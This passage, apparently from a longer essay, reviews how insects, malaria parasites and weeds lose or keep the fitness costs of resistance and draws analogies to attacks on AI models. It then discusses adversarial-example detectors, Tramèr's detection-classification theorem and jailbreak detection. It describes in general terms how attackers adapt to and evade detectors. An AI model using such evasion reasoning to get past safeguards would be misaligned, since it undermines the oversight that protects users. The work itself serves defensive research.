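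Research on other insects adds to these doubts. *Fluctuating Asymmetry Spotted Wing Drosophila* (Lewandowska-Wosik and Chudzińska, 2024) reports asymmetrical wing veins in the first generation of fruit flies raised on food with low doses of insecticide, so exposure alone can produce asymmetry. *Patterns of developmental stability of Chrysopa perla L* (Clarke, 1993) compares lacewings from polluted sites around an agrochemical factory with lacewings from clean sites, and reports no significant difference in the asymmetry of four body features. Outright abnormalities in two features were more common near the factory, so the pollution had probably affected the insects without measurably increasing their asymmetry.

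### A cheaper form of resistance around Montpellier

Blowflies kept their resistance mutation and evolved to offset its harmful side effects. Among mosquitoes in southern France, one resistance variant replaced another that had done the insects more harm.

In 1969, mosquito control around Montpellier began using organophosphorus insecticides against *Culex pipiens*, the common house mosquito, along a strip of coast, leaving the land further north untreated. Guillemaud, Lenormand and colleagues (1998), in *Evolution of resistance in Culex pipiens*, analysed 8,724 mosquitoes collected between 1973 and 1996 from 52 places along a line from the sea inland. Mosquitoes move a great deal along this line, so a resistance variant that did no harm where there was no insecticide would eventually become about equally common everywhere. A variant that stays common on the coast and rare inland must put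 its carriers at a disadvantage inland.

The first variant, A1, appeared in 1972 and made mosquitoes produce far more of an esterase that protects them from the insecticide. In the mid-1970s close to 90% of mosquitoes near the sea had it, but the share fell steeply inland, which indicates that A1 also had a large harmful effect on them. A second variant, A4-B4, arrived in 1984. It also caused overproduction of esterases and gave about the same protection, but it was never much rarer inland than on the coast. In spring 1993 each variant was present in slightly more than a fifth of mosquitoes near the sea, but only A1 was rarer inland. By 1996 A4-B4 had reached about 60% and A1 had dropped to about 10%.

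Other changes complicate this history. Resistance through another gene, *ace-1*, appeared in 1977 and made A1 less useful to mosquitoes that had both. In 1991 the authorities largely switched to a bacterial toxin that the esterases don't protect against. Guillemaud and colleagues think the switch favoured A4-B4 because, with little insecticide around, the variants differed mainly in how much they harmed the mosquitoes carrying them. They could not establish why A4-B4 was less harmful. The amounts of extra enzyme were similar, at roughly 70 times the normal level for A1 and 50 times for A4-B4. They saw no sign that a modifier had evolved for A1.

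*Resistance Gene Replacement in the Mosquito Culex pipiens* estimated the advantages and fitness costs of the successive esterase variants in the same area. The second variant gave the same advantage as the first at a lower cost, but the third, which then began to replace it, gave a larger advantage at a higher cost. A population can therefore return to a form of resistance with a higher cost if the extra protection outweighs it. Attackers might likewise accept more noticeable side effects to get past a stronger defense.

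### A normal copy beside the resistant one

The *ace-1* resistance has a harmful side effect that looks unavoidable. Organophosphorus insecticides kill by blocking acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears a signalling chemical from the gaps between nerve cells. In the resistant form, a single altered building block makes it harder for the insecticide to attach. But *Forty Years of Erratic Insecticide Resistance Evolution in the Mosquito Culex pipiens* (Labbé, Berticat and colleagues, 2007) explains that the insecticide and the signalling chemical compete for the same site on the enzyme. As a result, the altered enzyme is more than 60% less active. Without insecticide, mosquitoes with two resistant copies of the gene have a fitness of 0.89, compared with 1 for susceptible ones.

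Some mosquitoes escaped this trade-off through gene duplication. Their chromosomes carry a normal copy of *ace-1* next to a resistant one, so they make both enzymes. The normal enzyme keeps the nerves working well, and the resistant one keeps them working when insecticide is present. In section 1's terms, the resistant enzyme needs its side effect, but the mosquito as a whole can do without most of it. So a defender who shows that one component of an attack always has a certain side effect should also check whether another component could make up for it.

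Duplicated chromosomes began to spread around Montpellier in about 1993. Labbé and colleagues expected them to replace the ordinary resistant variant, because earlier estimates had given them an advantage of 3–6% over it. But their frequency stopped rising at about 22% in 1996. Breeding experiments showed that this was because each of the two different duplications present was nearly lethal to mosquitoes that inherited it from both parents. Mosquitoes with only one copy of a duplication, or with one copy of each, were healthy. The researchers suggest that each duplication had damaged a different neighbouring gene or carried along a harmful mutation.

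So the duplications removed one harmful side effect of resistance and introduced another, which hardly mattered until they became common. They may also have kept a better duplication from spreading. A new duplication is so rare at first that mosquitoes almost always inherit it from only one parent, and the existing duplications already do almost no harm when inherited that way. A duplication without the flaw would therefore have little advantage over them at first, when an advantage would matter most. On Martinique, a different duplication without this flaw almost completely replaced the ordinary resistant variant.

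*Anopheles gambiae*, the main malaria mosquito in Africa, has a duplication of the same gene. Assogba, Djogbénou and colleagues (2015) measured the duplication's advantages and disadvantages in *An ace-1 gene duplication resorbs the fitness cost associated with resistance*. They first crossed the duplication into a standard susceptible strain eight times, so that other genes would have little influence on the comparison. The last three rows of the table give the dose of an insecticide that kills half the larvae, as a multiple of the dose for susceptible larvae.

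| | Susceptible | Duplicated | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died before adulthood | 29% | 43% | 71% |
| Days to adulthood | 8.2 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Larvae per female | 37.6 | 33.1 | 21.5 |
| Bendiocarb dose | 1 | 3.1 | 229 |
| Fenitrothion dose | 1 | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| Chlorpyrifos-methyl dose | 1 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

The duplication removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the difference on each of the first three measures. Males with it also competed for mates as well as susceptible males did. The remaining average differences between duplicated and susceptible mosquitoes were not statistically significant, but the difference in mortality (43% against 29%) came close (p = 0.06) and would matter a great deal in nature if it is real. The mosquitoes with the duplication also lost much of their protection, especially against bendiocarb. Assogba and colleagues expect the duplication to do best where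 treated and untreated areas lie close together, because a mosquito there benefits from moderate resistance with little loss of fitness.

Assogba, Milesi and colleagues (2016) later found, in *The ace-1 Locus Is Amplified in All Resistant Anopheles gambiae Mosquitoes*, that the resistant strain in this experiment had three identical resistant copies of the gene on each chromosome. The 71% mortality in the last column therefore doesn't show the harm from a single resistant copy, which nobody had measured in this species. All 173 resistant field mosquitoes that the team tested had some kind of duplication.

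Extra resistant copies increase protection but also have a drawback. The five-copy strain withstood higher doses than the three-copy strain, but its larvae died slightly more often (73% against 64%, a difference that could be due to chance). When the researchers let the two versions compete in cages without insecticide, the five-copy version became rarer within five generations.

One likely reason is that each duplication also copies about ten neighbouring genes unrelated to resistance, and the mosquito then makes too much of their products. In *Adaptive deletion in resistance gene duplications in the malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, Assogba, Alout and colleagues (2018) report a deletion that removes these extra genes from a copied stretch but leaves *ace-1* in place. They found it in 229 of 236 field mosquitoes that had only resistant copies. It was spreading in West Africa and had crossed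 into a related species. They infer from this spread that the deletion reduces the harm from the duplication, which is plausible but less direct than comparing mosquitoes with and without it.

### The dispute over how often resistance is costly

These insects could lose the costs of resistance only if they had them at first, and biologists disagree about how common such costs are. Gassmann, Carrière and Tabashnik found in a 2009 review that costs were frequent in insects resistant to Bt toxins, insect-killing bacterial proteins that some crops now produce. ffrench-Constant and Bass doubt that costs are frequent in insecticide resistance generally. They want researchers to take resistant insects from the field and study them there, to compare resistant and susceptible insects that differ as little as possible apart from the resistance gene, and ideally to let them compete directly.

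Recent work still often falls short of these conditions. Hafez and Abbas (2026), in *Realized Heritability and Fitness Costs of Diflubenzuron Resistance in Musca domestica L*, selected house flies in the laboratory for 42 generations until they were about 320 times as resistant as an unselected strain, then compared the two strains' life histories. Many other genes can change in frequency over 42 generations, so a difference between such strains need not come from the resistance itself. Hardstone, Lazzaro and Scott (2009), in *The effect of three environmental conditions on the fitness of cytochrome P450*, used a stronger design, crossing two closely related mosquito strains and following the resistance gene for 12 generations without the insecticide. They inferred a fitness cost, but only under laboratory conditions.

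Laboratory studies can also miss real costs because caged insects are kept warm and well fed. ffrench-Constant and Bass describe a study of *Culex pipiens* mosquitoes overwintering in caves in southern France. Changes in the frequency of resistance variants over the winter suggested a cost as high as 42% for overproduced esterases and about 7% for mosquitoes with two resistant *ace-1* copies. Costs can also differ by sex. In fruit flies, one form of DDT resistance increased the number of eggs females laid but reduced the fitness of males, so a study of females alone would have found only a benefit.

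Some forms of resistance probably never had a cost. ffrench-Constant and Bass recount that Hartley and colleagues examined 21 museum blowflies caught before organophosphorus insecticides existed. Two already had the mutation that protects against malathion, one of these insecticides. That mutation only reduces the activity of esterase-3, and researchers have seen no fitness cost from it. None of the 21 had the diazinon mutation, which fits the view that it arose later. The sample is too small to prove this, since a mutation present on 1% of chromosomes would be missing from 21 flies about two times in three. Similarly, aphids that live on tobacco had evolved a way to break down nicotine before anyone used neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides modelled on nicotine, and this also protected them from those insecticides.

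Researchers may disagree partly because they measure at different times. Blowflies from Victoria in the early 1980s would have counted as a case of resistance without harmful side effects, although the mutation was still harmful by itself. Researchers who study insects from the field measure the harm left after any modifiers, replacements and duplications have had their effect, so even if they find little, the harm could have been large at the start.

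*Distribution of Insecticide Resistance Genetic Markers in the West Nile Virus Vector* found that the *ace-1* resistance mutation was rare in mosquitoes from south-eastern Romania after Europe had banned the insecticides that favour it. It also cites a significant decline in the mutation in Lebanon after a switch to a different class of insecticide. Both findings fit the measured cost of the mutation, but the decline in Lebanon is stronger evidence because the mutation may never have been common in Romania.

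A similar change has just begun in Italy, which stopped using diflubenzuron against mosquitoes after June 2025. *Allelic Survey and Population Genomics in a Hotspot of Diflubenzuron Resistance* found that resistance variants were still present in *Culex pipiens* in the Emilia-Romagna region. Mosquitoes that researchers had selected for resistance in the laboratory developed more slowly and survived the winter less well as larvae. Wild resistant mosquitoes also differ in their metabolism and outer covering, so their disadvantage could be larger or smaller. The coming years should show whether it is large enough to make resistance decline.

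## Costs of resistance that did not go away

Malaria parasites that resist the drug chloroquine and weeds that resist triazine herbicides often remained at a disadvantage many years after resistance first appeared. In Malawi, the disadvantage was large enough for sensitive parasites to take over again once doctors stopped prescribing chloroquine. The weeds are more useful for predicting which disadvantages will last, because researchers know how the mutation that protects them also slows their growth.

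### Chloroquine in Malawi

Chloroquine was a standard malaria treatment for nearly 40 years in the mid-20th century. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, began to resist it in South America and Southeast Asia in the late 1950s, and resistance reached Africa by the end of the 1970s, according to *Once Effective Anti-Malaria Drug Shows Promise Again in Africa*, an article by NIAID, the US government's institute for infectious diseases. By 1993 the drug worked in fewer than half of patients in Malawi. The country became the first in Africa to replace it, with a combination of sulfadoxine and pyrimethamine.

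Researchers can identify resistant parasites by a mutation in *pfcrt*, the gene for a transporter protein. Kublin, Cortese and colleagues (2003), in *Reemergence of Chloroquine-Sensitive Plasmodium falciparum Malaria after Cessation of Chloroquine Use*, looked for the mutation in samples from Blantyre, Malawi. The share of infections with it fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000, and they found none in 2001. Between 1992 and 2000, the ratio of resistant to sensitive infections fell by an average of more than a third each year. Private sellers still offered chloroquine during this time (*Azithromycin-chloroquine and the intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in pregnancy*), so resistance probably harmed the parasites more than this rate suggests.

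Kublin and colleagues also found that chloroquine cleared all 63 of the symptomless infections they treated in 2001. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with some immunity often clear parasites without a drug. *In-Vivo Efficacy of Chloroquine to Clear Asymptomatic Infections in Mozambican Adults* reports a later trial among men in which chloroquine cleared 49 of 50 such infections within 72 hours, but 12 of 26 cleared with a placebo.

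Laufer, Thesing and colleagues (2006), in *Return of chloroquine antimalarial efficacy in Malawi*, randomly assigned 210 children with uncomplicated malaria in Blantyre to chloroquine or the drug combination that had replaced it twelve years earlier, and followed them for 28 days. Treatment failed in 1 of the 80 children analysed in the chloroquine group and in 71 of the 87 in the other group. Chloroquine's efficacy was 99%, compared with 21% for the combination.

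### How sensitive parasites came back

Sensitive parasites could have returned because a resistant parasite mutated back and its descendants spread, or because some sensitive parasites had survived and multiplied. If the sensitive parasites all descended from one recent mutant, they would have nearly the same DNA on either side of the *pfcrt* gene. *Return of chloroquine-susceptible falciparum malaria in Malawi* (2010) examined samples from 1992 to 2005 and found that this DNA varied a great deal among the sensitive parasites of 2005, so they must have come from many different parasites that had survived the years of heavy chloroquine use.

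In Malawi, sensitive parasites outcompeted the resistant ones, which did not lose their resistance. Attacks on AI models have no such competitors, so the more relevant finding for AI is that the resistant parasites were still at a disadvantage after more than a decade in Africa. It isn't clear why other mutations had not made up for this disadvantage. One possibility is that malaria parasites reproduce sexually inside mosquitoes, which can separate such mutations from the resistance gene.

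Resistance later fell similarly in other African countries. *The return of chloroquine-susceptible Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Zambia* reports that resistance fell from 95% in 2001 to 26% in 2006 and was undetectable in the district of Nchelenge some years later. In the part of Mozambique where the placebo trial took place, the marker fell from 84% in 1999 to 1 of 108 samples. *Recovery and stable persistence of chloroquine sensitivity in Plasmodium falciparum parasites* found resistance in only three samples from northern Uganda between 2013 and 2018, after the country dropped chloroquine from its official treatments in 2006.

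### Where resistance persisted

In South America and Southeast Asia, resistance to chloroquine persisted for many years after people began using less of the drug. One likely reason is that some people kept using it, which also slowed the decline of resistance in parts of Africa. *Patterns of chloroquine use and resistance in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a 2008 report that only 3% of children with suspected malaria received the newer treatments that the World Health Organization recommended, which suggests that many still received the old drugs.

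Another explanation is how common malaria is. Where people catch it often, many become partly immune and carry parasites without feeling ill. They don't take the drug, so drug-sensitive parasites can survive in them. *Decreased prevalence of the Plasmodium falciparum Pfcrt K76T and Pfmdr1 and N86Y*, a study from eastern Zambia, suggests that this is why sensitive parasites returned first where malaria was common. Where malaria is less common, patients treat a larger share of infections, so few sensitive parasites may be left to spread again.

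Malawi's experience with the replacement drugs shows that these conditions are not enough. The country stopped using sulfadoxine and pyrimethamine as its main treatment in late 2007, but *The effect of local variation in malaria transmission on the prevalence of sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine resistant haplotypes* reports that highly resistant parasites persisted five years later. The parasite and the country were the same as before, so the different outcome is probably due to the resistance itself or to how much people kept using the drugs. If this resistance harms the parasite very little, five years may be too short to see a decline.

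### Why triazine resistance slows plants down

Triazines are herbicides that stop photosynthesis. In a plant's leaves, light sets electrons moving along a chain of molecules. One of these, plastoquinone, collects electrons at a site on a protein called D1. *Effects of Environmental Conditions on the Fitness Penalty in Herbicide Resistant Brachypodium* explains that these herbicides compete with plastoquinone for the site, which leads to free radicals that kill the plant. The first report of resistance came in 1970, in a weed called common groundsel.

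In most triazine-resistant weeds, a single amino acid in D1 has changed from serine to glycine. *Fitness costs associated with evolved herbicide resistance alleles in plants* (Vila-Aiub, Neve and Powles, 2009) describes how this change makes triazines attach to the site less well, so the plant survives, but also makes electrons pass through less efficiently, so the plant photosynthesizes less. The site still has to admit plastoquinone, which attaches in a similar way to the herbicide, so one change affects both.

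Researchers can measure how much this mutation alone slows growth by using repeated crosses, as McKenzie's group did with blowflies. The gene for D1 is in the chloroplast, which these weeds inherit only from the mother plant. If they pollinate resistant plants with pollen from sensitive ones for several generations, the offspring keep the resistant chloroplasts, but nearly all their other genes come to match the sensitive plants'.

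*Triazine resistance in Senecio vulgaris parental and nearly isonuclear backcrossed biotypes* (McCloskey and Holt, 1990) compared resistant and sensitive common groundsel, first in the original plants and then in plants bred to have nearly the same nuclear genes. After 57 days, the original resistant plants had only 26% of the above-ground weight of the original sensitive ones. With matched genes, the figure was 72% in one comparison and 55% in the other, so the mutation had caused only part of the original difference. Photosynthesis per unit of leaf area was only about 10% slower in the resistant plants. Small losses like this add up because a plant that grows less also has less leaf area to catch light.

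The mutation reduces crop yields too. Breeders have produced triazine-tolerant canola, an oilseed crop, so that farmers can spray the weeds around it. In *Growth and yield differences between triazine-tolerant and non-triazine-tolerant cultivars of canola*, Robertson, Holland and colleagues (2002) compared a tolerant variety with a nearly identical one that lacked the trait, spraying neither with triazines. Across 22 crops in Australia, the tolerant variety yielded 26% less on average.

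Researchers had known about this yield loss for about 25 years by then, and breeders had strong reasons to eliminate it. Breeders choose which plants to cross, as an attacker chooses what to change, so their failure is stronger evidence of a lasting cost than the same result from random mutation would be. Farmers still grew the tolerant varieties, which made up more than 90% of the canola crop in Western Australia, because weed control was worth more than the lost yield.

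### Conditions that hide the cost

How much resistance reduces fitness depends heavily on where the plants grow. *Effects of the triazine-resistance mutation on fitness in Amaranthus hybridus (smooth pigweed)* (1996) compared resistant and sensitive pigweed plants with matched genes over three years. In a glasshouse, the resistant plants did only slightly worse. In the field, their fitness relative to the sensitive plants averaged 0.62 but ranged from 0.24 to 1.12, so they sometimes did better. Their relative fitness fell to 0.26 when they competed with many neighbours.

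Light also matters. In *Fitness effects of a photosynthetic mutation across contrasting environments* (2000), resistant pigweed grew and reproduced less than sensitive pigweed in bright light but equally well in dim light, probably because the lack of light, rather than the speed of electron transfer, limits photosynthesis in dim conditions. In canola, the loss was larger when water was short. The tolerant variety turned light into plant matter 11% less efficiently than the other variety with full irrigation and 30% less efficiently with partial irrigation.

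*Triazine Resistance in Phalaris Paradoxa* (1987) describes a resistant grass that had the usual change from serine to glycine but grew as well as the sensitive form or better. This does not prove that the mutation was harmless, because the two forms may have differed in other genes. The resistant plant may have compensated for the mutation, or it may have been unusually vigorous to begin with. Instruments could still detect an abnormal pattern in its chlorophyll fluorescence, the faint light that leaves give off during photosynthesis. An attack on an AI model could likewise stop making the model's answers worse and still cause unusual activity inside the model.

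Other weeds also show signs of partial compensation. Vila-Aiub and colleagues describe a suggestion that resistant plants make up for slower photosynthesis by putting more nitrogen into their leaves. Insects prefer leaves with more nitrogen and eat more of the resistant plants. If the suggestion is right, the extra nitrogen reduces one cost of resistance but adds another, as the gene duplications in mosquitoes did.

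### When a cost is hard to remove

A resistance mutation that alters a part the organism needs does not always have a lasting cost. The streptomycin-resistant bacteria and the mosquitoes with altered acetylcholinesterase also had such mutations, but the bacteria recovered through changes in neighbouring proteins, and the mosquitoes recovered much of their fitness by adding a normal copy of the gene. Researchers know of no similarly effective repair for D1 in weeds. A normal copy of the gene would probably not help, because triazines would block the normal protein and the plant would still produce harmful free radicals.

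The cost of resistance can also disappear if a less harmful form of resistance replaces the original one. *From knowledge to action* (Cutti, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) lists seven known mutations in the gene for D1 that make weeds resistant. The most common is a change from serine to glycine. None of the other six has displaced it, presumably because they protect less well or do more harm.

Herbicides that block ACCase, an enzyme grasses need to make fatty acids, are a good comparison. Mutations at seven positions in this enzyme can give resistance, and some do the plant no measurable harm. Vila-Aiub and colleagues report that in a large French survey of black-grass, a weed of cereal fields, the most common of these mutations had no detectable harmful effect, while the rarest made the plants grow worse. The number of possible mutations therefore matters less than whether any of them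 protects the plant well and does it little harm.

Some weeds resist herbicides without any change to the part that the chemical attacks. Some populations of annual ryegrass, for example, resist photosynthesis-blocking herbicides by making more of the enzymes that break them down. Photosynthesis stays intact, but making the enzymes takes resources. Vila-Aiub and colleagues found nearly 20% less growth in plants that used such enzymes against two other types of herbicide, and the reduction was larger in plants competing with wheat. This drawback has a different cause from the one in triazine-resistant weeds, so a test for slow electron transfer would miss it.

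The harm that comes with resistance therefore lasts only if the same change causes both, no other change can undo the harm without large drawbacks of its own, and no other form of resistance works as well with less harm. The same conditions apply to an attack on an AI model. For triazine resistance, the main evidence that no such repair or alternative exists is that none became common over decades.

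### Using the cost to control resistance

Farmers have sometimes made resistance rarer by using less of a herbicide for a few seasons. Vila-Aiub and colleagues cite a ryegrass population in which resistance to glyphosate fell from 45% to 11% of plants after three years of reduced exposure to the herbicide.

But a herbicide usually favours resistant plants much more strongly than resistance harms them. If triazine kills 90% of sensitive weeds and no resistant ones, the ratio of resistant to sensitive plants rises tenfold in one season. If resistant plants have a relative fitness of 0.60, undoing that rise takes about four and a half seasons without triazine. The table gives the number of triazine-free seasons needed in other cases, ignoring seeds dormant in the soil.

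| Sensitive weeds killed in one triazine season | Seasons to undo it at a relative fitness of 0.60 | Seasons to undo it at a relative fitness of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9.0 | 5.0 |

A farmer who grows maize sprayed with triazine one year and soybeans the next gets only one season without triazine for each season with it. Unless the spray works poorly, resistance will still increase, though more slowly than it would with triazine every year.

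Farmers can improve these odds by making resistance more harmful to the weeds. Triazine-resistant weeds are often unusually sensitive to certain other herbicides. *Herbicide susceptibility and biological fitness* found that resistant lambsquarters, another common weed, was 36–79% more susceptible to four of them. *Biorational management tactics to select against triazine-resistant Amaranthus hybridus* tested one of the four, bentazone, on pigweed in soybean fields. Low doses reduced the performance of resistant plants relative to triazine-sensitive ones from 0.60 to 0.40. Planting the soybeans in closer rows, which should have increased competition, made no significant difference. The results varied so much between years that the study advises against relying mainly on these methods.

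For AI developers, the equivalent would be a pair of detectors chosen so that changing an attack to evade one makes it easier for the other to catch. Alternating between two detectors without this property would give attackers less to adapt to at any one time, but adapting to one detector would not make their attacks easier for the other to catch.

Withdrawing a herbicide can also fail because resistant plants differ in how much resistance harms them. Vila-Aiub (2019), in *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds*, describes goosegrass plants with two kinds of glyphosate resistance. One mutation gives moderate resistance at no measurable cost. A double mutation gives strong resistance but does great harm to plants that inherit it from both parents. Vila-Aiub simulated what would happen over 50 generations without glyphosate:

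| Gene variant | Share at the start | Share after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Double mutation | 53% | 2.8% |
| Single mutation | 46% | 97% |
| Sensitive | 0.09% | 0.2% |

The costly variant nearly disappears, but almost all the plants are still resistant. A detector might have the same effect if it stopped attacks with an obvious side effect and left attackers using attacks that never had one.

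Even where sensitive organisms return, resistance can come back when the chemical is used again. According to NIAID, the Malawi researchers warned that resistant parasites from neighbouring countries would probably spread quickly if doctors resumed routine use of chloroquine too soon. The researchers expected to use it again only in combination with other drugs.

Cutti and colleagues consider mixing or rotating herbicides the most feasible strategy today. Much of the benefit comes from the second herbicide killing weeds that resist only the first, which works even if resistance does not otherwise harm the plant. They also count 113 reports of weed populations that resist two or more types of herbicide. In annual ryegrass, increased activity of a single gene for breaking down herbicides protects against five types, so a farmer could rotate through all five and never put those plants at a disadvantage.

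## Detectors of altered images

Researchers tried to detect attacks on image classifiers by their side effects years before they tried this with language models. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, provided that the attacker may change the image only by a limited amount. Detection had seemed easier to researchers, who had found it very hard to build classifiers that label altered images correctly.

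### What the early detectors measured

Some detectors measured how sensitive an image's label was to further changes. It seemed that an attacker limited to small changes could push an image only just past the boundary between two labels, so another small change should often move it back across. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind, A²D, which measures how large a change is needed to give an image a different label. The change needed is usually smaller for altered images than for ordinary ones.

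Other detectors examined a neural network's features, the successive lists of numbers it computes from an image before producing a label. An altered image of a panda that the network labels "gibbon" still looks like a panda, so its features should be unusual for a gibbon. Detectors measured how far these features were from those of real gibbons. Simpler detectors used only the network's final output and flagged images it labeled with unusually low confidence.

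A third group looked for unusual statistics. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) made the most general case for this, arguing that adversarial images come from a different distribution than ordinary ones, so statistical tests can tell them apart. Its test needed 10 to 100 images at a time. For single images, the researchers trained the classifier to put adversarial inputs in a separate class. This either caught more than 80% of them or forced attackers to make changes more than 150% larger.

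All three arguments reasonably described the attacks that existed then, but none showed that every altered image that fools a classifier must have the trace it described. Tramèr recounts that researchers who re-evaluated published detectors in 2017 and 2020 broke many of them.

One possible reason is that attackers can choose from an enormous number of altered images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of that class varied in only 10 to 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to something the network would confidently classify as a cat.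 Salvatore and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why adversarial images exist, but it may also explain why a single trace is hard to rely on, since a detector that rules out some of these images may leave many others.

### How a detector can be turned into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem requires a way to measure how much an attacker has changed an image. Computers usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8.

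A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly however the attacker alters them within the limit. A classifier with a detector has an easier task, because it may also reject an altered image. It must still accept the unaltered image and label it correctly, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

Tramèr proved that a system with a detector that is robust to changes of size *e* can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is at least as accurate against changes of size *e*/2. The classifier works as follows:

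1. Run the detector on the image. If the detector accepts the image, output the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the images within *e*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an original image *x* up to distance *e*, and an attacker has turned *x* into *z*, which is at most *e*/2 away. If the detector accepts *z*, the label is correct, because *z* is well within distance *e* of *x*.

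If the detector rejects *z*, the search will find an image the detector accepts, because the original image *x* is accepted and lies within *e*/2 of *z*. The search might find another accepted image, *y*, first. But *y* is at most *e*/2 from *z*, and *z* is at most *e*/2 from *x*, so by the triangle inequality *y* is at most *e* from *x*. The detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within *e* of *x*, so the label of *y* is correct too.

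Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. Suppose someone sends each binary digit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is invalid, so the receiver knows there is an error. The receiver can also try to correct it by choosing the nearer valid message. This works if 000 arrives as 010, but fails if it arrives as 110, which is closer to 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In the theorem, the original image corresponds to a valid message and the attacker's change to the noise.

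### Comparing detectors with the best classifiers

The theorem gives a way to judge whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr considers a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Few readers would have known whether to believe this result, because there were no established detectors to compare it with. By the theorem, though, it implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%, so the implied classifier would have improved on it by about 11 percentage points, on a problem that many researchers had worked on for years.

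Classifiers have improved since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers against a standard set of attacks, uses a limit of 8/255. Its top CIFAR-10 entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it was still in first place. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports a slightly higher robust accuracy of 74.97%.

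At 4/255, the top entry's accuracy must be between 73.71% and 93.68%. The classifiers behind Tramèr's figure of 79% labelled about 88.5% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of at most 64.58% at 8/255. About two-fifths of that drop in accuracy had occurred by 4/255. If the same is true of the top entry, its accuracy at 4/255 would be roughly 86%, and the imaginary detector would beat it by about 4 points instead of 11.

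A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would still be very surprising, because it would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that classifiers will level off at about 90%, however large they become. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer matched their labels. The researchers estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

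Tramèr applied the same test to 14 published detectors. For each one that did not report its robust accuracy directly, he added the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracted the total from 100%. This estimate is cautious because the total can count the same image twice. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known. The table shows the four detectors that were tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit on how much each pixel value could change.

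| Limit on changes | Robust accuracy with the detector | Best known classifier at half the limit (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The detector in the second row is one of the two exceptions. The gap was seven points or less in three of the other 12 cases, including two detectors tested on different image collections, but it was much larger in most.

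One detector for handwritten digits had been reported to work well even when attackers could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

Tramèr thinks the makers of these detectors more likely reported results that were too optimistic than solved a famous problem without noticing. Most of the makers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks but treated the results as if they held for all attacks. Those who did try adaptive attacks probably used weak ones.

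### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so a robust way of classifying images must exist. The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust to changes of size *e*/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of size *e*. Detection is easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change.

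The classifier in the theorem is also far too slow to use, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a neural network. Someone could therefore in principle build a good detector even if nobody could build an equally good practical classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by letting them run slowly. A shortage of training data seemed to limit their robustness, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. On CIFAR-10, the standard training method reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images and failed only on new ones.

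This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. The model that currently leads RobustBench was trained on 300 million artificial images, so developers can now turn computing power into training data to some extent. But that computing power goes into training, while the slow classifier in the theorem does all its extra computation after training.

The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Some attacks change a few pixels a great deal, as when an attacker puts a conspicuous sticker on a road sign. Researchers usually describe such attacks by the size of the patch, which does not obey the triangle inequality, so the theorem does not cover them.

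It does not carry over directly to jailbreaks either. We can define a distance between two texts, for example by counting the characters that differ, but jailbreaks have no limit on that distance. A prompt to a language model also rarely has just one correct answer. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows why this matters. It compares detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means either giving a correct answer anyway or refusing to answer.

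For classification, there is a proof that a defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them, and vice versa, however much the attacker changes the input. A defender with a mitigated system can run it beside the original model and flag any input that the two label differently. With generated text, the same comparison would flag almost every prompt, because two good models will usually word their answers differently.

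Gluch and Goldwasser then construct a text-like task, in which each input has many valid outputs, where mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist. The task is artificial and reveals little about ordinary chatbots, but the result rules out a general proof that detection and mitigation are equally hard. In their framework, detection is never easier than mitigation, because a defender who detects an attack can mitigate it by refusing to answer.

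### Detectors with a mathematical guarantee

Certified detectors come with a proof that no attack within a given limit can get past them. An adaptive attack cannot break the proof, so their results are a good test of whether the theorem describes what is achievable in practice.

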